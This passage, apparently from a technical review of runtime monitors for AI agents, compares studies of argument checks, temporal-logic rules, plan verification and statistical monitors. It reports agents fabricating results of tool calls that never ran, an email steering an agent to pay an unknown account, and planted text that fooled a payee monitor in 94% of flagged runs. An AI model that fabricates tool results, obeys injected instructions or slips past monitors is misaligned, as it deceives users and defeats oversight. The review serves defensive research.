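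### The effect of one wrong argument

Gurram used the validator to measure what happens when an agent sends one valid but wrong argument. Gurram's code intercepted the first tool call in a run and changed one value, for example replacing London with Manchester. The tool then returned Manchester's weather, and the agent continued. Each altered run had a matching unaltered run with the same task and model.

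Across 1,085 pairs from seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and no call failed validation, the rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Two models were barely affected, but only because they seldom completed a valid call that the change could spoil.

Of the 516 tasks that agents solved in the clean run, 286 went wrong after the change. In 157 of those, the agent never repeated the call with the right value. A panel of three language-model judges detected little of the effect, measuring an increase of only 2.5 percentage points.

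An ordinary grounding check would also miss these errors. If the agent reports Manchester's temperature as London's, the check passes because the number appears in a tool result. Gurram's validator catches the error because it ignores results from calls about the wrong city. A live monitor could similarly compare the city in the call with the city in the request, although this is harder when the request doesn't name the city. Gurram suggests this only as future work because the test of it was partly circular.

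### Results from calls that never ran

Agents sometimes report the result of a call that never took place. Gurram used a detection rule to look for such fabricated tool use in 13 agents and found it in 0% of runs for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, rising to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These are minimum figures, because the rule found only about two thirds of the runs that a language-model judge flagged. The judge agreed with 96% of the runs that the rule flagged.

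Most of these cases involved a flaw in the harness. It didn't stop the model after a tool call, so the model could write the call and a final answer in the same response. The harness gave priority to the answer and ended the run without executing the call, so the answer contained whatever result the model had predicted. For the nine commercial models, this happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which the harness executed no tool call.

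The same model can behave quite differently in another harness. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs here, but in 93.5% with a standard function-calling interface. A harness can prevent most of these fabrications by stopping the model after each call, or by rejecting any answer that comes with a call the harness hasn't run. A coverage check would catch the rest if it counted only executed calls, not every call the model wrote. Signed receipts serve the same purpose. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) reports that they exposed 94.2% of fabricated tool references.

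### Comparing a monitor with random abstention

Gurram also tested a monitor that doesn't use a language model. It withholds the answer after the second tool or schema error in a run, or if the answer contains a number that appears in no tool result. The monitor takes about 7 microseconds per run, compared with 3.6 seconds for the agent's own model.

At first the monitor seems to work well. On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, it reduced the share of tasks that ended in a wrong answer from 55.8% to 32.8%. But a monitor that withholds answers at random also reduces wrong answers. If a share *w* of all answers is wrong and the monitor withholds a share *a* at random, then

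wrong answers that reach the user = *w*(1 − *a*)

The monitor withheld 33.5% of answers. Withholding the same share at random would have reduced the 55.8% to 37.1% (55.8% × 0.665), so only about 4 points of the 23-point drop came from how the monitor chose which answers to withhold.

An unmonitored run had wrongly answered 85% of the tasks on which the monitor abstained because of repeated errors, but only 24% of those on which it abstained because of an unmatched number. The second figure is well below the 56% expected by chance, partly because the unmatched-number rule treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported numbers.

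These scores came from the unreliable text matching, so Gurram scored the GPT-4o-mini runs again with the validator, which could judge 475 of the tasks. The monitor had abstained on 186 of those 475. The unmonitored run had answered 100 of the 186 wrongly, whereas 186 tasks picked at random would have included about 130 wrong answers. Differences between repeated runs explain part of this gap, but the result is not evidence that the monitor works. The monitor was also no better than chance with three open-weight models, whose answers only the text matching could score.

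The error rule also didn't detect wrong arguments, because the altered calls produced no errors. It fired on 3.2% of runs with an altered argument and 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without one.

### Why the two studies reach different verdicts

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that code-based checks reduce fabrication, while Gurram finds that a monitor built from such checks mostly just withholds answers. The monitors differ in several ways.

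| | Kaynar and colleagues | Gurram |
|---|---|---|
| An answer fails if | None of its main values appears in a tool result, or a total does not recompute | Any number is missing from the tool results |
| Language model in the monitor | Yes, for advice and the drift stage | No |
| After an alarm | The agent may revise its answer once | The user gets no answer |
| Comparison | The same agents with no monitor | Random abstention at the same rate |

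What happens after an alarm probably matters most. A monitor that can only withhold answers can't correct a wrong one, and each false alarm keeps a correct answer from the user. If the agent can revise, a false alarm may cause only a short delay, and a true alarm may lead to the right answer. Each task in the first study also had a second route to the data, which agents could try after an alarm.

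The monitor that allows revisions clearly beats random abstention. To reduce fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% by withholding answers at random, a firm would have to withhold about 38% of them, and correct answers would fall from 45.6% to about 28%. With the monitor, correct answers rose to 56.3%. A better comparison would be to have agents revise randomly chosen answers with the same amount of advice. Kaynar and colleagues didn't run that test, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from detecting bad answers and how much from the advice and the second attempt.

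Some evidence suggests that a warning about a suspicious tool result should include advice on what to try next. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, used code to detect suspicious results and add a warning that the agent was free to ignore. In a separate audit, the code flagged 79.6% of hidden faults and 1.39% of healthy results. Across four models, agents completed 28.1% of the faulty tasks with the warnings and 10.9% without them. The warnings listed other tools the agent could try, and they had no measurable benefit without that list. A general caution worked as well as a precise description of the fault.

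The difference also comes partly from how strict the number rule is. A rule that rejects any number that doesn't appear in the tool results will reject many correct totals unless the monitor also recomputes them. The error rule in Gurram's monitor depended on a weakness of the harness, which didn't show the agents their tools' argument schemas. Once the harness showed the schemas, most malformed calls disappeared and the rule fired on only 2.7% of runs.

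### How old the tested models are

Gurram's 13 agents are all at least a year old, and the oldest, GPT-3.5-Turbo, is from 2023. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B and the three Qwen2.5 models date from 2024. Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached general release in the first half of 2025. Current models may well make fewer malformed calls and notice more wrong arguments, so the error rates should not be applied to them directly.

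Kaynar and colleagues tested both old and recent models, and the two Llama models from 2024 account for much of the 17.3% average fabrication rate. Newer models also fabricate when given partial data. DeepSeek-V4, the newest of the four agents, fabricated in only 5.5% of all faulted runs, but in 27.2% of those with partial data.

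## Rules that cover a sequence of tool calls

Some failures can be detected only by looking at several calls together. For example, whether a payment is safe may depend on where the agent found the account number, which only the earlier part of the trace can show.

Runtime verification checks for such failures. Someone writes a rule about the whole history of a run, and a program evaluates the rule each time a new event arrives. The method is older than language-model agents, and engineers use it on hardware designs and industrial control systems.

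### A rule about payees

Suppose the firm wants its accounts assistant to send money only to payees who already appear in its account data. A formal version of this rule needs three building blocks:

- "Always" (□) means that the rule must hold at every event in the run.
- "Once in the past" (♦) means that something was true at this event or an earlier one.
- "For every payee" (∀*p*) means that the rule applies to each payee separately, so a record of one supplier doesn't justify a payment to another.

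Together they give:

□ ∀*p* (transfer(*p*) → ♦ known(*p*))

Under this rule, the agent may transfer money only to a payee that has already appeared in the account data. A monitor looks for violations, meaning transfers to a payee with no earlier record.

This notation belongs to metric first-order temporal logic. "First-order" means rules can refer to particular values, such as payees, and "metric" means they can set time limits. Kekatos and colleagues evaluated such rules with MonPoly, an existing monitoring program.

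The monitor doesn't have to reread the trace after each event. For the payee rule, it only needs a list of known accounts, which it extends after each lookup and searches before each payment. In the speed tests, MonPoly processed at least 52,000 events a second and used at most 14 MB of memory, so it would hardly slow an agent down.

Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a programmer could write the same check in ordinary code. But the formal version is a single line that an auditor can read, and the firm can run it on any monitor that supports the language.

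### Two runs with the same three calls

Kekatos and colleagues illustrate the rule with two banking runs that use the same tools as the accounts assistant. In both runs, the agent calls `read_inbox`, then `get_transactions`, then `send_money`.

| Call | Legitimate run | Run steered by an email |
|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | Returns an invoice from a regular supplier | Returns an email that tells the agent to "pay the March difference" to a new account |
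| `get_transactions` | Returns an earlier payment to the supplier, so the monitor adds that account to its list | Returns the same history, so the monitor adds the same account |
| `send_money` | Goes to the supplier's account, which is on the list, so the rule passes | Goes to the account in the email, which is not on the list, so the monitor raises an alarm |

A check on the last call alone can't distinguish the two runs unless someone maintains a list of approved payees. The payee rule instead builds its list from the trace.

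The rule will also raise false alarms. The monitor cannot distinguish a new supplier's first invoice from a fraudulent one. It can also flag a regular supplier if the agent looks up too short a period. In the example at the start of this report, the accounts assistant had only requested transactions since 1 March when it paid Harlow Print's March invoice. None of those transactions involved Harlow Print, so the payee rule would have flagged the run even though nothing was wrong with it.

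### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues measured detection and false alarms by replaying recorded runs through the monitor, without running any agent. Most of the runs came from two security benchmarks.

*AgentDojo* (2024) has 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. The tasks involve office work, banking, travel booking and the messaging service Slack. The attacker's instructions sit in data that the agent reads during the task. Code inspects the simulated environment to decide whether an attack succeeded, for example by checking whether money moved. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that this avoids relying on a language model's judgement.

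*STAC* (2025) contains 483 attacks, each made up of calls that look harmless individually but do damage together. They succeeded against the tested agents 91.2% of the time on average. The benchmark has no healthy runs, so it can't provide a false-alarm rate.

The researchers began with five general rules covering destroying data, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or devices. Each rule requires an approval at some point before the risky action. A program sorted the tools into these categories by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in their names, and recognised approvals in the same way.

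On AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%). They also flagged 36 of 123 healthy runs (29.3%). With so few healthy runs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 22% to 38%. On STAC, the rules flagged the harmful last step in 347 of 483 chains (71.8%).

If 1% of a firm's runs were under attack, about 2.4% of alarms, or roughly one in 42, would be real attacks at these AgentDojo rates. Kekatos and colleagues accept that the general rules are not accurate enough to block calls and suggest using them to select runs for human review.

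The averages hide large differences between the four kinds of task.

| AgentDojo tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

In banking, the rules flag nearly every attack because they flag nearly every run. In travel, they flag attacks only slightly more often than healthy runs.

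An alarm is more useful if it comes before the damage. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the last harmful call, usually one call earlier. In another 17.7%, the first alarm came at that call, which a harness could still have blocked. Ordinary parts of the task may have triggered some of the earlier alarms, since the same rules often fire on runs with no attack.

On R-Judge, a set of 571 labelled agent records, the same rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involve harmful text, such as bad advice or a privacy leak, which a rule about the order of calls can't detect.

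### Why the general rules only recognise risky actions

The general rules are meant to distinguish an approved deletion from an unapproved one. But none of the AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so the monitor flags every action in a risky category. A list of risky words would give the same verdicts without temporal logic.

Kekatos and colleagues audited the three benchmarks to find out how often their records include the information such rules need.

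| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Real timestamps | None | None | None |
| State before and after a call | None | None | None |

Searching more thoroughly for approvals doesn't help much. When the researchers searched STAC's user messages instead of its tool names, they found language granting permission in 39 of the 483 chains, but only three chains had it before the harmful step, where it could have made a difference.

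The shortage seems specific to attack benchmarks. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires agents to confirm changes with the customer, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contain explicit permission before the agent changes anything. But τ-bench has no attacks, so it can't measure detection either. Kekatos and colleagues suggest combining its conversations with AgentDojo's attack labels.

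These recordings also can't be used to test time limits, because they have no timestamps, so the researchers wrote short logs of their own. In one, the rule set a limit of 24 hours after the user's consent, and the monitor allowed a data export at 12 hours and flagged the same export at 48. This confirms that the language can express time limits, but not that such rules would catch real attacks.

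Rules that recognise approvals by name can also miss attacks. In one STAC attack, the agent called `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The rule raised no alert because it counted `confirm_for_deletion` as an approval, even though the agent had made that call itself.

An early version of the word list included "ack", short for "acknowledge". Those letters also appear in `invite_user_to_slack`, so 595 calls to Slack tools counted as approvals and suppressed every later rule in the same run. After Kekatos and colleagues corrected the list, detection on the Slack tasks rose from 40.3% to 63.9%. They corrected it after seeing the first results, but the error was obvious and they also report the earlier figures. Three other ways of sorting the tools gave detection rates of 69.0% to 79.9% on AgentDojo, with false alarm rates of 26.0% to 43.9%.

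### What the payee rule adds

The payee rule doesn't need approvals or timestamps, so the researchers could test it on the AgentDojo banking runs. For the office tasks, they wrote a similar rule that flags an email to anyone who hasn't appeared earlier in a contact, participant or sender field.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any unapproved payment | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
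| Payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| Any unapproved message or export | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

The payee rule nearly halves the false alarms but loses about an eighth of the detections. Some of those lost detections may not have been real, because a run counts as detected if the rule fires anywhere in it. A run can therefore count as detected when the broader rule fires on the user's own legitimate payment.

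Five fewer alarms in 25 healthy runs is weak evidence, so Kekatos and colleagues also pooled the runs of all the models in AgentDojo's records. The payee rule removed alarms from 75 of 700 healthy banking runs. It could not add any, because it fires only where the broader rule does. The more informative result is that detection fell by much less than false alarms did.

Even so, if 1% of runs were under attack, only about 2.9% of the payee rule's alarms would be real, compared with 1.8% for the broader rule. The payee rule also helps less as part of a larger set. Replacing the broader rules with the two new ones, while keeping the other general rules, reduced false alarms across all four kinds of task only from 29.0% to 24.2%, because healthy runs still triggered the other rules.

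### Where the monitor's own information comes from

Planted text could make an unknown payee look like a known one, as described in the discussion of logging. In the banking test, it removed the alarm from 94% of the runs that the payee rule had flagged. The text misled only the monitor, because the agent had already made its calls when the recordings took place.

Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by counting an account as a known payee only if it came back in the reply to a lookup the agent issued, so text that merely looks like account data no longer counts. With this change, the planted text removed no alarms, and the rule flagged the same number of attacks and healthy runs as before.

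They then measured what each additional piece of information in the trace contributes, using the banking runs.

| What the trace records | Successful attacks flagged | Healthy runs flagged | Alarms removed by planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The type of action | 79.2% | 44.0% | Not applicable |
| Also the recipient | 70.0% | 24.0% | 94% |
| Also the lookup that each value came from | 70.0% | 24.0% | 0% |
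| Also approvals | No data | No data | No data |
| Also times and states | No data | No data | No data |

The last two rows are empty because none of the 1,545 banking runs contains an approval or a timestamp. The second and third rows have the same detection and false-alarm rates, so a firm that tested only on ordinary traffic and unmodified attacks would have no reason to prefer the safer rule.

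The safer rule still doesn't help if an attacker controls the tool that answers the lookup. The firm also has to specify which lookups count. The agent calls `read_inbox` too, so a rule that allowed account numbers from any reply would allow one from a fraudster's email. The accounts assistant should take known payees only from the bank's data. A later section covers how rules like this one cope with attacks their writers didn't anticipate.

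### Checking the order of calls between agents

Three other systems apply rules to sequences of calls, at different points in a run. The simplest is Oroboro, a Python package described in *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025). Its notation comes from tools that test hardware designs. A developer defines events, such as a call to a particular tool, and combines them into patterns.

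The test used a demonstration system from Google in which a main agent answers questions about the weather and hands greetings and farewells to two other agents. One rule required that a transfer to the greeting agent be followed by a call to `say_hello` and then a transfer back. Oroboro checked the rules before each tool call.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three agents, the rules flagged none of ten runs. With a small Llama 3.2 model in the greeting and farewell agents, the rules flagged three of ten. In the failed run that the paper shows, the greeting agent said hello and then transferred control to itself. The alarm identified the event at which the sequence broke, which would help a developer fix the problem.

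The rules raised no false alarms in the 17 correct runs, but that is too few to estimate a rate, and all 20 runs used the same two-line script. The rules checked only which tools the agents called and where they transferred control, so a correct sequence that ended with the wrong city's weather would have passed.

### Scoring and correcting a procedure with AgentLTL

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, check much more than order. Their language can also cover the arguments of a call, the number of calls and the grounding of the answer. Each rule has a weight, and a run receives a score between 0 and 1:

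score = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all the rules)

For example, if three rules have weights 3, 2 and 1, a run that breaks only the second scores 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67.

The same rules can score a finished run or check each call before it executes. To check a call, AgentLTL adds it to the trace so far and looks for rules that the extended trace would definitely break. It checks rules about what must eventually happen only at the end of the run.

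Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial procedures with 2 to 50 required calls. They compared unsupervised runs with runs under two types of intervention. The first blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the model, but let the call through if the model repeated it. The second was stricter and ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

| Model | Score, unsupervised | Score with warnings | Score when violations end the run |
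|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Warnings raised the scores of five models and slightly lowered those of the two that scored best without supervision. Ending the run was the worst option for three models (four according to the paper's text), because a model that has been cut off can't correct its mistake. In a real system, ending the run could also leave work half done. If the harness stopped the accounts assistant between paying an invoice and marking it as paid, the next run might pay it again.

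A higher score did not always mean better answers. Warnings raised the share of correct answers by only 1.9 percentage points on average. Without supervision, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of calls, yet 94.4% of its answers were correct. Qwen3-Next-80B followed the procedures much more closely but got only 43.3% right. The rules for each task came from a single reference run, so they could penalise a model for harmless changes, such as making several calls at once. If a clinic requires a check for drug interactions before every prescription, skipping the check is a failure whatever the result. But a strict rule about order will mostly produce false alarms when the order doesn't matter in itself.

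### Verifying a plan before the first call

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts checking before the agent calls any tool. A language model first writes a plan that sets out the possible calls and the conditions for each branch. A theorem prover, a program that checks logical proofs, then tests whether every path through the plan obeys the rules. If any path doesn't, the model gets an explanation and tries again, up to eight times.

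One airline rule lets an agent cancel a booking only after confirming that the customer hasn't flown any part of it. A plan that skips this step fails before the agent acts on the booking. Another rule requires a refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation, which is a provenance rule much like the one for payees.

The agent may still depart from its plan, and some plans never pass every check, so a monitor also tests each call against the rules and the trace so far. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can see the plan's remaining steps and look for another way to finish the task.

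He et al. tested four models on 207 tasks from airline and retail customer service and from work with files and documents. No run broke any of the rules when the models had both verified plans and a monitor. With verified plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini committed 12 violations on the 50 airline tasks and Gemini 3 Flash committed 22.

The perfect record is less impressive than it sounds, because the monitor blocked calls using the same rules that the researchers used to count violations. Violations of a policy that nobody had turned into a rule were not counted. Writing the rules took a few hours for each set of tasks, and the researchers corrected some and added others while auditing the results.

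The effect on completed work is better evidence in Soteria's favour. The table shows the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed.

| Tasks | Soteria, no violations | Best alternative, no violations | No guardrail, violations ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 88.0% | 56.0% | 64.0% |
| Retail (114) | 90.4% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Files and documents (43) | 18.6% | 11.6% | 30.2% |

In customer service, the plans helped the model do better than it did with no restrictions. With files and documents, it completed fewer tasks than the unrestricted agent, but more than half of the tasks the unrestricted agent completed involved a violation.

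Planning also raised the average cost of an airline task with Opus 4.6 from $0.32 without a guardrail to $0.80, because Soteria writes a new plan each time the customer replies. The file and document tasks needed only one plan each, and their cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

| | Oroboro | AgentLTL | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Order of calls and transfers between agents | Order, arguments, number of calls, and support for the answer | Order, arguments, results, and the origin of values |
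| When | As each call is about to start | Before each call, or after the run | Before the first call, then before and after each call |
| What follows a violation | A report | A warning, a block or the end of the run | A block, with the rest of the plan as guidance |
| Main result | Flagged 3 of 10 runs with a small model and none of 10 with a strong one | Warnings improved compliance in 5 of 7 models | No violations of its own rules, and more tasks completed than with other guardrails |

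None of the three studies reports how often its rules would interrupt healthy runs in ordinary use, so their results can't be compared directly with the 29.3% from the replay study.

### What a monitor can decide from a single run

Monitors of this kind cannot enforce some rules, however good their logs. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which policies a program can enforce by watching another program run and stopping it when necessary. According to the summary in *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, such a monitor can reject a run only because of what has already happened in it, so it can enforce a rule only if every violation becomes certain at some definite point in the run.

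Let *P* be the set of runs that a rule allows. For every run *τ* outside *P*, there must be a step *i* such that

∀*σ* : *τ*₁…*τ*ᵢ*σ* ∉ *P*

Here *τ*₁…*τ*ᵢ is the run up to step *i*, and *σ* is any possible continuation. So once the run reaches step *i*, no later step can make it acceptable. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties.

"Never pay an unapproved payee" is a safety property. If the agent's fourth call pays an unapproved payee, the run has broken the rule no matter what happens next, even if the bank returns the money. The harness can inspect the call before it goes out and block it.

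A rule such as "the refund is eventually paid" is called a liveness property. A monitor can never prove from the record so far that the rule has been broken, because a customer who has waited a week or a month may still get the refund the next day. Any alarm it raises could therefore be a mistake.

The usual solution is to add a deadline, which gives the rule a definite point of failure. If the rule is "The customer receives the refund within 14 days", a monitor can raise an alarm if the refund hasn't arrived when the fifteenth day begins. But it can't prevent the failure, because it can't stop time from passing or make the bank pay. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) extended Schneider's analysis to this problem by separating the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The accounts assistant's monitor can prevent a call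 to `send_money`, but can only observe a payment that a colleague makes on the bank's website.

The end of a run can also serve as a deadline. One of Soteria's rules for file tasks requires the agent to read back any file it writes. Soteria checks that every successful path through the plan includes this step, and checks again for unfinished obligations when the agent tries to complete the task. This works because the agent can do the missing step itself. It would not work for a refund that the bank pays three days after the run ends.

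Other rules can't be checked from one run because they compare several runs. In the calendar example from Doshi et al., the assistant must not reveal the reason for a medical appointment to colleagues. A strict version of this rule would require the assistant's email to be the same whatever the appointment was for. A single email can't prove that, because it doesn't show what the assistant would have written if the appointment had been with a dentist.

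Doshi and colleagues replace this with a stricter rule that a monitor can check. Every piece of data carries a label that states who may see it, anything derived from private data is also private, and `send_email` may not receive data that the recipient may not see. They tested the design in a formal model, where an automated search found leaks without such rules and none with them. They had not yet tried it on a working agent. The rule may block harmless emails. If the harness can't determine which parts of a message are derived from the private appointment, it has to treat the whole message as private, including a request to move the meeting to three o'clock.

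## Statistical monitors and second-model judges

Rules catch only the failures someone thought to describe. A firm may have no rule against an accounts assistant reading the same mailbox thirty times, or abandoning an invoice halfway to reorganise the supplier list. Two kinds of monitor can raise an alarm without a specific rule. A statistical monitor learns patterns from earlier runs, and a model judge is a second language model that checks the trace for failures.

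### Learning from healthy runs

Most firms have many healthy runs and few labelled failures. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) therefore presents a monitor that trains only on healthy runs. It converts each step into 43 to 60 numbers that describe the text produced, the model's uncertainty about its words, and the action taken, including the tool and any error. The monitor predicts the next step's numbers from the steps so far, and the gap between the predicted and actual numbers is the surprise. If the accounts assistant normally calls `get_transactions` after `read_inbox`, a second and third `read_inbox` will each produce a small surprise.

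The predictor is an echo-state network, whose internal connections are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the last layer and takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a conventional recurrent network. In use, the monitor takes less than a millisecond per step, including computing the measurements.

### Adding up small surprises

Single odd steps are often harmless, so an alarm that looks at one step at a time needs a high threshold. It will then miss a run that goes slightly wrong at every step. Dubey's monitor instead keeps a cumulative sum, a method that dates from 1954:

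*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *κ*), with *S*₀ = 0

Here *z*ₜ is the surprise at step *t*, scaled against healthy runs, and *κ* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The monitor raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long healthy stretch doesn't offset the surprise from a later failure.

Suppose every step has a surprise of 1.5, the allowance is 0.5 and the threshold is 4.5. Each step then adds 1 to the sum.

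| Step | Surprise | Cumulative sum | Alarm if the sum exceeds 4.5 | Alarm if one surprise exceeds 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | No | No |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | No | No |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.0 | No | No |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4.0 | No | No |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5.0 | Yes | No |

The per-step threshold would never trigger an alarm, however long the run continued. If the surprise had dropped to zero after step 3, the sum would have fallen by 0.5 per step and returned to zero at step 9.

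Dubey records the highest sum in each of a set of healthy runs that the monitor did not train on, then sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of these sums, such as 5%, exceeds it. The monitor keeps separate sums for text, uncertainty and actions, and uses the largest, because a change in the four uncertainty measurements could get lost among the others in a single sum.

### Which failures the monitor detected

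Dubey evaluated this monitor and several variants on 2,823 runs from three agent frameworks, three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper's introduction says 770 of the runs used real tools, but a later section says all of them did. The lower figure is more likely, because the paper lists mock tools among its limitations.

Most of the failures were injected. Detection varied widely between types of failure, and between the nine sets of runs that Dubey compared.

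| Injected failure | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| One tool error leads to others | 17–100%, and at least 55% in seven of nine sets |
| The agent suddenly changes its goal | 66–86% in four of five sets |
| The tool returns damaged JSON | 5–50% |
| The tool returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

The monitor does best when a failure changes what the agent does. An agent that receives the wrong document may behave just as it would with the right one. Dubey therefore added nine measurements of the content, such as how well a result matches the query and whether its JSON is valid. Detection of corrupted content rose from 27% to 58%, and detection of behavioural failures rose from 74% to 79%. The new measurements didn't help where the corruption left the recorded text unchanged, and they can't detect a wrong number that looks plausible.

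Naturally occurring failures were harder to detect. In 30 runs with a setting that makes the model's word choices more random, agents failed 11 times. The monitor missed all seven runs that stopped without giving an answer. A five-line check for a final step that was empty or contained only a tool call found all seven, with no false alarms. The monitor caught one of three fabricated counts. Eleven failures are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that the results for injected faults may be too optimistic.

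### Why the monitor needs recalibration

A monitor that learns what is normal for one agent may flag another agent's healthy runs as abnormal. Dubey trained a monitor on healthy runs by Qwen2.5-7B and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and types of fault. It flagged 75% of Llama's healthy runs.

The monitor's AUROC was 0.527. This is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen failing run higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. When Dubey recalibrated the monitor on healthy Llama runs, the AUROC rose to 0.885.

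According to Dubey, the healthy runs have to match the conditions of use, including the model's settings, the tools and the usual response times. A firm that changes its model or adds a tool needs to collect new healthy runs and set the threshold again. Even that may not be enough, because in the experiment on natural failures the monitor still flagged 36% of healthy runs when Dubey matched the randomness setting.

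### How many steps remain

A cumulative sum needs time to build up. The accounts assistant pays an invoice in only three tool calls, so an alarm that requires five unusual steps would come after the payment.

To measure this effect, Dubey compared the monitor with a simpler detector on 1,002 runs with injected faults. The simpler detector has no memory and only measures how far each step is from the healthy average.

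| Steps left after the failure began | Advantage in detection rate over the simpler detector |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 9 percentage points |
| 4 to 8 | 14 percentage points |
| 9 or more | 40 percentage points |

Dubey also tested the monitor on 1,882 runs by other agents, taken from *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Its AUROC was 0.745, so it ranked runs reasonably well. But with a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy runs, it detected only 4.8% of failures. If the false-alarm rate was on target, random alarms would have detected about as many. Of the failing runs, 61% ended within three steps of the error. When at least nine steps remained after the error, the monitor detected 50.9% of failures and the simpler detector 17.0%.

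### Comparison with deterministic checks

Dubey then compared the monitor with two of the answer checks described earlier by applying all three to the same runs. One check recomputes totals, and the other confirms that the agent made every required call.

| Method | Failures caught | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing totals | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recomputing totals and checking coverage | 96% | 0 of 63 |
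| Statistical monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |

The checks raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, but their true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 5.7%, the upper end of the usual 95% interval. At that rate, 63 healthy runs would still produce no false alarms about 2.5% of the time (0.943⁶³ ≈ 0.025). If only 1% of runs failed, a 5.7% false-alarm rate would make about six in seven alarms false. The checks still look better than the monitor, whose interval runs from roughly 10% to 29%.

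The detection rates are a less fair comparison, because Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting failures in these same runs, which favors the checks over the monitor. Dubey therefore tested the unchanged checks on another 120 runs with new versions of the tasks. The check that recomputes totals caught 54% of failures, and both checks together caught 93%. Neither flagged any of the 64 healthy runs. Together they caught all 36 arithmetic errors but only four of eight hallucinated answers.

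Llama 3.1 8B failed 110 of the same 120 tasks. The checks caught every failure and flagged none of the ten healthy runs, but ten runs are too few to estimate the false alarm rate reliably.

The tasks suited the checks because each had a total that code could recompute and a known list of required calls. Many requests to an accounts assistant have neither. The main advantage of the statistical monitor is that it doesn't need a total or a list of calls.

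### Checking the shape of a result

A third check tests whether a tool's result matches one of the forms the tool can return. It works much like the output schema for `get_transactions`, except that one tool may have several valid forms. The check flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs, so its false-alarm rate is probably below about 0.2%.

The check caught 46% of runs in which Dubey had corrupted the context (the material the agent reads from its tools). It also caught 44% of loops, probably because Dubey had caused them by interfering with the tools. It flagged none of the other injected failures, which is surprising for a format check because they apparently included damaged JSON.

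The check raised an alarm within one step of the fault in 215 of the 218 runs it flagged. A harness could therefore withhold the result before the agent acts on it, whereas a cumulative sum may need several more steps to raise an alarm.

### Asking a second model

A model judge doesn't need healthy runs or a rule for each failure, and it can read explanations and requests that simple code can't interpret. However, its accuracy is harder to predict. In a simulation, Dubey assumed a judge would detect 90% of failures and raise false alarms on 2% of healthy runs. In Dubey's test of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 161 prompts, the model detected 54.8% of failures and had a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. The 95% intervals are wide (44 to 65% for detection and 2 to 13% for false alarms), but both exclude the assumed values.

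Dubey had planned to save money by using the judge only on suspicious steps. With the assumed accuracy, this design kept 82% of the detections the judge would make if it reviewed every step. With the measured accuracy, it kept 43% while using about 6% of the calls.

The two monitors may still be worth combining because they miss different failures. The judge recognised all 21 changes of goal but only 18% of the runs with corrupted context. The statistical monitor caught every case of corrupted context in the same set of runs.

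### What the judge reads

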